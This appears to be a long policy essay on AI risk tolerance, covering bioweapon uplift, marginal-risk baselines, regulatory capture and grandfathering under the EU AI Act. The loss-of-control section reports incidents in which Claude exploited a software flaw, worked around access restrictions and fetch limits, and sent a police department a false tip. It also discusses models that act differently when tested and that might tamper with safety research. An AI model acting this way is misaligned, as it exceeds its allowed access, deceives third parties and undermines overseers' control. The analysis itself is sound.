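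Doctors would know broadly how a biological weapon hurts people, whether or not AI helped to make it. AI would change who could make one. The scarcity of experts is a defence, and a model that supplied the expertise would remove it. Vaccines, disease monitoring and checks by companies that make DNA to order would still help, but they would have to protect against more attackers.

Terrorists have killed few people with biological weapons so far. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its biological attacks killed no one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. This record is reassuring only while attackers still lack the skills they lacked then. Similarly, the clean record of an AI model that can't yet cause a catastrophe doesn't show that a more capable model would be safe.

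AI help with weapons doesn't replace any older danger, but AI help with vaccines could prevent many deaths from natural disease. Developers may be able to partly separate the two. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed hazardous material from models' training data. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the dangerous knowledge, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing information, and because vaccine research is related to the removed material, the model might also become less useful for that research.

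### Loss of human control

People lose control of an AI system if it acts against their wishes and they can't stop it. Anthropic describes a scenario in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of AI safety research, and so makes a later disaster more likely.

Sabotage by AI is partly an old hazard. Human employees commit it too, and organisations respond by limiting access, keeping logs and having a second person check important work. Anthropic recommends similar measures for AI. But checking works best when the checker is independent, and two copies of one model may share the same flaw. Anthropic also warns in its policy that AI may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, so developers would have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence of its own safety.

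There is also no record from which to estimate the worst case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without AI and estimates how much AI adds, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Ziosi and colleagues similarly point to the lack of relevant historical data.

Small failures of control have already happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four types. Its model Claude:

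- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip. The model left the name and contact fields empty and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description.

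Anthropic says these actions had minimal effects and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. The harms were familiar, since people also send false tips and get around paywalls. But no human wanted the false tip sent, so the threat of punishment could not have worked as it does on many human offenders.

The incidents are weak evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. In most of them Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, which is very far from seizing control of anything important. Anthropic responded by restricting some kinds of internet access during testing. The incidents are better evidence that the people in charge did not always know what their models could reach or what they had done. In the July cases, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according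 to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that society can handle most of AI's dangers with the kinds of defence it already uses. In its phishing example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters are a better place to stop the fraud. The paper likewise favours general improvements in cybersecurity and biosecurity, which help whatever tools an attacker uses.

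On loss of control, "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between what an AI system can do and how much power people give it. It argues that a company is unlikely to put a system in charge of anything critical until the system has proved reliable at less important tasks. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail those tasks, so the company wouldn't give it more power. The paper accepts that a model might deceive its developers, but regards this as an engineering problem, and considers catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discusses.

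This argument is persuasive against fears about an error-prone system, but it works less well for one that behaves reliably because it detects that people are watching. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The argument also assumes that companies give AI systems power deliberately, but in July a model got internet access because of a misunderstanding.

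Ziosi and colleagues think frontier AI both amplifies existing risks and brings "qualitatively novel challenges". Companies have started to address new risks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers expanded their safety frameworks in 2025 to cover misalignment or AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Most frameworks still concentrate on a short list of known dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Meta committed to looking for new kinds of risk after releasing a model.

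Narayanan and Kapoor's later writing narrows the disagreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Kokotajlo and other researchers who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that "strong AGI", if companies built and deployed it in the near future, would not be a normal technology. So they disagree largely about how soon strong AGI will arrive and how quickly people will hand over important work to it, and much less about whether such systems would fit the old precedents.

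Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes the middle position that AI's everyday effects resemble those of earlier computing, while its worst risks resemble those of nuclear technology. He proposes watching for signs of a break with the past, such as AI systems improving their own training without human oversight, or harm growing faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it. Both are sensible things to watch for, but the second would be a late warning for a regulator who has to decide in advance.

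### Marginal risk and the rail principle

For an old hazard, a developer can often estimate marginal risk, the amount that a model adds to a baseline, more easily than the total risk. It can test whether beginners do better with the model than with an internet search, even if nobody knows how likely an attack is. Koessler and colleagues recommend this approach for risks that AI worsens, but want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

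European railways use the GAMAB principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. It applies to the system as a whole, so a designer can make up for a weakness in one part with an improvement in another. If designs get safer over time, the benchmark gets stricter. The principle works well when a new signalling system replaces an old one, because the old system's risk disappears. But a new AI model often adds to the risk from earlier models, because people can keep using them.

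Suppose that a type of attack kills 10 people a year without AI, and that each new model would add 2 deaths a year. A company may release a model only if the total is no more than 3 deaths above the baseline. Only the first model meets this limit if the baseline is always the world before AI, but every model meets it if the baseline is reset after each release.

| Number of models proposed | Deaths a year with a fixed baseline | Deaths a year with a baseline reset after each release | Deaths a year under the rail principle |
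|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 50 | 10 |

With a fixed baseline, the second model would bring the total to 14 deaths, so its developer has to add safeguards before release. If the baseline resets, every model passes because it adds only 2 deaths. Five companies that each release four models could then raise the toll from 10 to 50 in one year without breaking the rule. Under the rail principle, even the first developer has to prevent the 2 extra deaths or offset them.

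A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because holding back a dangerous model may prevent few deaths if a rival has already released a similar one. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows that a second dangerous model adds no misuse risk only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from combining the two. Accidents such as bad medical advice also increase with the number of users.

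Marginal-risk reasoning is weakest for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent, and with ten models it is nearly 10 percent. A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* compares this to a badly run laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, which would be just as dangerous if other laboratories were careless too.

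Williams and colleagues also imagine someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. If each owner counts only the harm their own mine adds, all five mines can appear harmless.

### The baselines that companies choose

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Amazon compares a model with publicly available research and tools such as internet search, a baseline that might include other models. Microsoft includes the open-weight models already available in its baseline. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a disaster would not happen without "this particular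 model", so a Meta model becomes less likely to reach it as rivals release similar ones.

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are useful, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others can relax their safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

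Anthropic uses both fixed and shifting baselines. To judge whether a model could help make new biological weapons, it compares the present with a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. For its overall decisions, its policy also lets it consider rivals' models. If it thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how rivals' models affected the decision. If that argument plays a major role, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. These rules make a shifting baseline easier to notice but don't prevent one.

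Several researchers want firmer limits. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. It recommends that they specify the baseline and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the last. Tse and colleagues would test a model less intensively if it is well behind the best closed models, but they tell developers to check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

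### What strict rules on AI would leave in place

Huber wanted regulators to compare a new product with the one it would replace, so his argument applies to AI only if strict rules would prolong a more dangerous hazard. Anthropic suggests that other companies' AI could be that hazard. It argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In this comparison, the careless rival corresponds to the old coal plant. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is a good reason to doubt a strict tolerance that binds only one company or country, but it is a much weaker objection to one that binds every serious developer. Every company can also make the same argument about its rivals at the same time.

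Another candidate is human error. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that before an organisation replaces a process with an AI system, it should compare the two. They point out that often nobody knows how well the old process works, because the results come too late or because people have always assumed it was safe. This comparison suits a system that reads medical scans, because a hospital can test both methods on the same patients. But a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, and may replace a dangerous process in one and a safe process in another.

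As with a new cure, AI's replacement of an older hazard counts against a strict tolerance only if it needs the kind of AI that the tolerance would hold back. Human drivers are involved in most of the roughly 40,000 road deaths in the United States each year, but driverless cars don't need a frontier general-purpose model, so a strict tolerance for such models would not stop them from replacing human drivers.

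A one in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone amounts to roughly 8 million expected deaths a year. To offset that risk on lives alone by replacing older hazards, frontier AI would have to prevent about 13 percent of all deaths worldwide. Preventing every American road death would justify an annual risk of only about one in 200,000. At one in 1,000, only a very broad advance against disease could prevent enough deaths, so the critic has to rely on the lives that would be lost if medical progress were delayed.

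The objection is stronger if the true risk is much lower. Suppose a frontier system has a one in ten million chance each year of killing everyone, or 800 expected deaths a year, and would save 40,000 people a year who could not be saved any other way. The risk would still exceed Russell's limit of one in 100 million, and prohibiting the system would result in about 39,200 more deaths a year on average. But a regulator could know this only if someone had shown that the risk was that low, and nobody yet knows how to show that for loss of control.

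## Advantages that strict entry rules give to established firms

When a strict rule keeps a new product off the market, whoever sells the old one makes more money. Companies may therefore support strict rules for reasons unrelated to safety, and critics accuse the leading AI developers of doing so. The accusation is relevant to premise 2, because a rule that keeps out a careful newcomer leaves customers with whatever the established firms sell.

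### Fixed approval costs

Huber's pesticide would earn $19 million but needs $20 million of tests, so it is never worth submitting for approval. A pesticide that would earn $200 million needs the same tests and still leaves its maker with $180 million. The cost of testing is *fixed*, meaning that it doesn't grow with sales, so it is a tenth of the large product's earnings but exceeds the small product's. Huber calls this "economies of scale in paying the price of being screened".

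Suppose the small pesticide would have taken $12 million of its earnings from an older product that is exempt from testing. The older product's maker keeps that $12 million without doing anything. It could spend almost that much lobbying for the test requirement and still gain, whether the new pesticide is poisonous or harmless.

### Stigler, Buchanan and Tullock

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry with enough political power would prefer control over entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal licences, but the number of licensed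 carriers kept falling even as the freight they hauled grew enormously.

Stigler also described an old industry using rules against a new technology. Trucks began to take freight from the railroads in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every state limited their weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, the limits were looser where railroads specialised in long hauls, which trucks could not yet do well. They were also looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were better. The last result suggests that damage to roads was a real concern, even though the limits also helped the railroads.

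James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock showed in 1975 that a pollution limit can raise the profits of the firms it restricts. *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) explains their model. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose 100 identical firms each make 10 tons of a product at a cost of $100 a ton, including a normal return for investors. Competition keeps the price at $100. The government then limits each firm's pollution, and the only way to comply is to make 9 tons. The cost rises to $102 a ton, but the product is scarcer, so the price rises to $108. Each firm makes an extra profit of $54.

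That profit attracts new firms, which push the price back down to $102. But if newcomers have to meet a stricter standard that adds $5 a ton to their costs, they stop entering once the price falls to $107. The old firms can then keep an extra $5 a ton for as long as the stricter standard applies only to newcomers. A pollution tax would not give them this gain, because they would pay for every unit they still emit.

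Later writers call the influence Stigler described *regulatory capture*, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his article. His theory is weakest at explaining where rules come from. An article in ProMarket (2021) points out that industries have opposed new regulations too often for anyone to believe that they generally asked for them, and finds the theory more useful for explaining what happens after a rule exists.

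### Evidence on entry and profits

The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required companies that wanted to build a cement plant to pay for an additional round of environmental certification and testing. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) uses two decades of data to estimate that firms' average cost of entering the market rose by 22 percent after 1990.

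Ryan then simulated a typical regional market with two existing firms and two possible entrants. With the higher entry cost, all four firms were in the market 40 percent less often. Prices rose by about 1.4 percent, buyers lost 2.8 percent of the value they got from the market, and the largest existing firm's profits rose by $33 million, or 6 percent. Existing plants also had to get operating permits, but these cost only an estimated $5 million to $10 million, so the largest firm still gained. The estimate of its gain is imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million. It also depends on the 1990 law having caused the later drop in entry.

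Ryan estimates the national loss to buyers and producers at $810 million or more, not counting the benefits of cleaner air. Some of those benefits would come from the lack of competition, because a market that makes less cement also pollutes less.

Strict rules can help or hurt small firms, depending on whether the cost of complying is fixed or rises with size. Pashigian's *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* (1983) studied the 20 manufacturing industries with the highest clean-up costs relative to their output. Small plants had 25 percent of those markets in 1977, and Pashigian estimated that they would have had about 32 percent without environmental regulation. But Becker and Henderson's *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* (2000) found that stricter rules in counties with polluted air reduced the number of new plants by 26 to 45 percent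 and shifted production towards small, single-plant firms. Regulators there pursued large plants harder, though large plants built before the rules still benefited from grandfathering.

Evidence is mixed on whether firms profit overall from being regulated. According to Keohane and colleagues, one study of share prices found that OSHA's cotton-dust standard made cotton producers more valuable, but a more comprehensive study found the opposite.

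### The charge against the leading AI companies

*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Nine days later, OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff had backed a bill that would let AI companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law.

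In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson compares AI companies to the airlines that captured the Civil Aeronautics Board. In the same column in The Patriot Post (2026), he tells them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that the investor Joe Lonsdale also expects the safety rules that Anthropic and OpenAI favour to create an oligopoly. His criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interested because he owns a stake in Anthropic, which would presumably profit from an oligopoly.

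"Cartel" describes the bill poorly, since companies can warn each other about hackers without limiting what they sell. It better describes an agreement to slow down. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, firms profit because the government makes them all produce less, which they could not legally have agreed to do among themselves. But a limit on capability, unlike a limit on output, binds the most advanced company first and lets its rivals catch up. A leading company that cared only about profit would therefore prefer a costly licence for newcomers to a limit on its own best model.

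Strict rules can also shut out open-weight developers, even if complying costs nothing on paper. Once developers have published a model's weights, they cannot obey a rule that requires them to monitor its users or withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Such a rule may be a sound safety requirement, but it also removes competitors that give their product away. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a letter against restricting open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late. Anthropic, which has never released such a model, did not sign, and Masnick writes in the headline that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Nvidia has an interest too, because it gains from having more AI developers to sell chips to.

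### What the companies lobbied for

If the leading companies mainly wanted licensing as a way to keep out rivals, one would expect them to ask for it. OpenAI did in 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models. But in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, and in May Altman told senators that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous.

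The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In Europe, companies lobbied to postpone parts of the AI Act.

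Anthropic took the other side in several of these disputes. Amodei argued publicly against the ban on state laws, the company endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the odd one out in nearly every policy fight.

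In 2025, most of the large companies tried to avoid binding rules. The charge that established firms seek strict rules for their own advantage fits Anthropic better, since it now supports a legal power to stop unsafe releases and sells no product that a rule against open weights would hurt. The charge also fits OpenAI better after September 2026 than before. But the laws that Anthropic supported put most of their duties on companies like itself.

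Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or an emphasis on the wrong goals. Fifteen said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, for instance by getting officials to focus on some risks and neglect others. These are opinions rather than measurements of influence, but they suggest that a company can capture a regulator by keeping it weak as well as by making it strict. An industry can also entrench itself while no rules exist, as Wansley found with fracking.

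### Size thresholds and relief for smaller firms

Critics of AI regulation often argue that small firms can't afford to comply. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) makes this case against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and New York City's requirement that employers audit their AI hiring tools every year. The argument is strong there because those laws cover organisations that merely use AI, including small ones. *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Fruits, Sperry and Stout, 2025) cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost businesses over $1 trillion in ten years, with at least $200 billion falling on small ones. That is about a fifth of the total, which doesn't show that small businesses would pay more than their share.

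Laws on frontier AI mostly exempt small firms. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at $100 million in spending on computing, but the final version uses a revenue test like California's.

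The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever the developer's revenue. The Act gives small firms simpler paperwork and priority in official test programmes. For many violations, it caps their fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while larger firms face the higher cap. Open-weight developers can skip some documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

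Rules that apply only above a computing threshold keep the fixed cost of compliance small relative to the cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a $20 million safety assessment adds 2 percent. The same assessment would cost ten times as much as training a $2 million model, but such a model is far below the threshold and therefore exempt.

Revenue thresholds are harder to defend on safety grounds, because revenue measures what a company can pay, not how dangerous its model is. In California, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product could train a very capable model without having to publish a framework. This would be a serious gap in a strict tolerance for catastrophe, because a system that could kill everyone is no less dangerous when its developer is small.

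A government could instead apply the same limit to every developer and spread the cost of proving compliance among them. Suppose four developers have revenue of $20 billion each, a fifth has $100 million, and each needs a $20 million assessment. A levy of about 0.125 percent of revenue would cover all five assessments. The small developer would pay about $125,000, and each large one about $25 million. American drug law already does something similar on a small scale by waiving the FDA's application fee for a small company's first drug.

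### When the newcomer is the incumbent's next model

An electricity company can profit from an exempt coal plant for decades without building anything. Leading AI companies can't profit from an old model for long, so they make most of the new frontier models that a strict rule would cover. The models that American officials held back in the summer of 2026, under what critics call de facto licensing, came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

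*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) points out that entry barriers usually hinder expanding firms as well as new ones, so the firms that benefit most are those with no plans to grow. No leading AI developer is in that position. If a company releases four frontier models a year and each needs a $20 million assessment, it pays $80 million, while a newcomer with one model pays $20 million. The established company still has an advantage if its revenue is much larger or it already has the staff and data to pass the tests. But it has far more reason to keep the rule reasonable than the owner of a grandfathered boiler has.

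If entry rules became so strict that almost nobody could release a new model, the companies with the best existing models would keep their lead, and their customers would have no better model to switch to. Fewer developers could also mean less danger, much as fewer cement plants meant less pollution, because each additional frontier system might escape control.

### Motive and merit

A company's reasons for supporting a rule are weak evidence about whether the rule is right. The railroads wanted weight limits on trucks because trucks were taking their business, but heavy trucks did break up bad roads. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known version of this point in 1983. Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans closed their competitors for a day.

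ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. A legislator who learns that Anthropic would profit from a rule has reason to examine the company's claims about risk more carefully and to look for evidence from people who don't stand to gain. If the evidence holds up, the company's profit is no reason to reject the rule.

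The motive matters more for a law's details. The railroads' interest explains why Texas would halve the weight limit for a truck that served a second station, which does no extra damage to the road, but it doesn't explain why a state would limit the weight of trucks in the first place. Legislators can look for provisions in AI laws that similarly help an established company and do little for safety. A requirement to use one company's evaluation methods would be suspect, as would a secret standard that only companies with good government contacts can learn about. Noah (2026) takes roughly this view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supporting regulation of AI but not leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

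## Exemptions for AI models already on the market

A company that already sells an AI product gains from a strict rule that exempts that product. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act contains several such exemptions. Most end on a fixed date. The main one that doesn't covers *high-risk systems*, the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Many of these systems can stay exempt for as long as anyone uses them.

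### What Article 111 exempts

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table combines the current dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* with the start dates in *Article 113*.

| Already on the market | Before | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | From 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 (the duty to mark their output) |
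| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Parts of large EU databases, such as the one for visas | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

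The Act's bans, such as those on some kinds of social scoring, apply to old systems too, as do privacy and discrimination laws. But the exemption for high-risk systems covers the companies that use a system as well as the one that sells it, so an employer with an exempt hiring tool doesn't have to follow the Act's rules on human oversight.

The cutoff for all high-risk systems was originally 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed it by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by two years for regulated products. The EU's two data-protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, pointed out in January 2026 that delaying the rules would also let more systems qualify for what they called the "grandfathering clause". They had objected to exempting existing systems since 2021, when the Act was still a proposal.

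### One sale before the deadline

The amendment also settled what counts as an existing system. If a company lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cutoff, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. This rule is in Recital 39 (official text on EUR-Lex), part of the explanatory preamble that courts use to interpret the law.

The exemption for coal boilers was narrower. Each boiler qualified separately, so a power company could not build a copy of an exempt boiler in 1985 and claim the exemption for it. The number of exempt boilers could therefore only fall, while the number of exempt copies of an AI system can keep rising for years after the cutoff, and each copy costs almost nothing to make.

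Suppose a company develops a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it only to private employers.

| Date | What the company does | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Sells the tool to one employer | No, they haven't started |
| 2028 | Sells the same tool to 300 more employers | No |
| 2029 | Learns that the tool ranks women too low, but leaves it alone | No, though discrimination law does |
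| 2030 | Redesigns the tool to remove the bias | Yes, if the change is significant |

A rival that launches an identical tool in January 2028 has to comply from its first sale.

As with the coal plant, the exemption can also delay the redesign. Suppose the better version would earn the company an extra €200,000, but making it comply with the Act would cost €300,000. The company would then keep the biased tool. If the Act required every hiring tool to comply by 2030, the company would have to pay about €300,000 for either version, so it would sell the better one.

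The exemption also ends under different conditions from the one for power plants. Under New Source Review, a change to an old boiler can end its exemption only if it significantly increases emissions. Recital 39 refers to any significant change in design, whether it makes the system more or less dangerous, so redesigning a hiring tool to make it fairer might put its exemption at risk.

Nobody yet knows how large a change must be to end a system's exemption. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act* explains that the Act links "significant change" to "substantial modification", which roughly means a change that the company didn't plan for. The Act's definition refers to changes planned in the first *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the rules. An exempt system never had one, so it is unclear which of its changes count as planned. The law firm's analysts think the vague wording might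 let regulators interpret it strictly. They also expect that most high-risk systems, which companies build for one specific purpose, will never need a significant redesign.

Disputes over which changes end an exemption may be even more common for software than they were for power plants, because companies update software far more often than they rebuild boilers. Companies will hesitate to fix old systems if regulators are strict, but if regulators are lax, a company could replace most of a system through a series of small updates and stay exempt, much as Duke Energy rebuilt its old boilers.

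### The incentive to sell early

Critics saw the problem before the amendment passed. Soares interviewed three of them in April for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, said the timetable gave companies a reason to sell systems before the rules began. He thought the incentive was greatest for the riskiest systems, because they have the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely. Bram Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, feared that companies would race to market before the deadline. In June, a group of civil-society organisations made the same objection in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026).

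Their reasoning is sound, and recital 39 strengthens the incentive to sell before the deadline. A single sale in November 2027 can save a company the cost of compliance on thousands of later units.

So far, though, these are predictions. None of the three critics named a company that had rushed out a system to avoid the rules, and there seems to be no published evidence that any has. The deadline is still a year away, so most of the rush may be yet to come. Any rush will also be hard to detect, since AI companies have many other reasons to release systems quickly.

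The earlier cutoff for general-purpose models is the nearest thing to a test of whether companies rush releases to gain an exemption. Any such model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 got two extra years to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Launching a week earlier would have given GPT-5 until August 2027, so either the model wasn't ready or OpenAI didn't think the extra time was worth much. This is only weak evidence about hiring tools, because the relief for GPT-5 would have been temporary and the Commission couldn't fine anyone until August 2026.

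### Reasons for exempting existing systems

According to Hogan Lovells, the original Act justified the exemption as a way to provide legal certainty, allow time to adapt and avoid disrupting the market. Disruption is a real concern when, for example, a hospital relies on a diagnostic system whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody may be left to do the compliance paperwork, and switching the system off could harm patients.

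The 2026 delay happened because the EU itself was late. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. A company complying without standards must guess what regulators will accept, and may have to redo the work later. Even the EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for delay might be at least partly objective.

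Late standards justify delaying the rules, but not permanently exempting tools sold before the rules apply. Once the standards exist, the maker of a tool sold in 2027 can use them as easily as the maker of one sold in 2028. The reliance argument is also weak here. The Act has been law since August 2024, so a company that launches a hiring tool in late 2027 will have had more than three years' notice of the Act's requirements for such tools.

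The cost of retrofitting is a better argument for exempting existing systems. A company that kept no record of its training data can't easily document the data years later. But Article 111 already requires retrofitting by August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A tool that ranks job applicants for a private employer is probably no harder to fix than one that does so for a city council. Giving both the same deadline would have left private companies two years and eight months to comply. According to Hogan Lovells, EU product-safety law normally sets a final date after which companies can't sell products that don't comply.

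### Older general-purpose models and their updates

The EU dealt with the retrofitting problem differently for general-purpose models. Their developers have to comply by August 2027, but they can leave out what they can't reasonably do. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer of an older model doesn't have to retrain it, or make it "unlearn" data, where any of these conditions holds:

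- It is impossible to do so for actions that the developer took in the past.
- Some of the information about the training data no longer exists.
- Retrieving the information would be a disproportionate burden.

The developer must use its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data to disclose and justify each such gap. This seems a sensible way to handle retrofitting, because it excuses developers from particular tasks but still requires the rest. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

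Developers and their customers keep modifying models, which makes it harder to decide which ones count as old. Shortly before the guidelines came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that every modified version of an older model should share its grace period, whoever made the changes. The firm called it "farcical" to regulate a minor tweak when the whole original model is exempt. A small company that adapts someone else's model also can't describe how the original works if the developer hasn't yet had to document it.

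The Commission partly agreed. An outside company becomes responsible for a modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If so, the modified model is a separate model with its own date, as a diagram in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) shows. The outside company's duties normally cover only the modification, but if the original posed systemic risk, the company has all the duties that apply to such models.

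The original developer gets more generous treatment, because everything it does to a model after the start of the main training run counts as work on the same model. Under the Commission's draft, a developer's own modifications could have counted as creating a new model, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the final version dropped this.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk, and published its weights in June 2025.

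| Date | What happens | Consequence under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The developer publishes the weights | It has until August 2027 to comply |
| March 2026 | A retailer adapts a copy, using 1 percent of the original computing power | The retailer has no duties as a model provider |
| June 2026 | The developer trains the model further, using 40 percent | It is still the same model, with the same grace period |
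| September 2026 | Another company does the same with its own copy | That company must comply at once |
| August 2027 | The grace period ends | The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks |
| 2030 | The developer withdraws the model | Other people's copies keep working |

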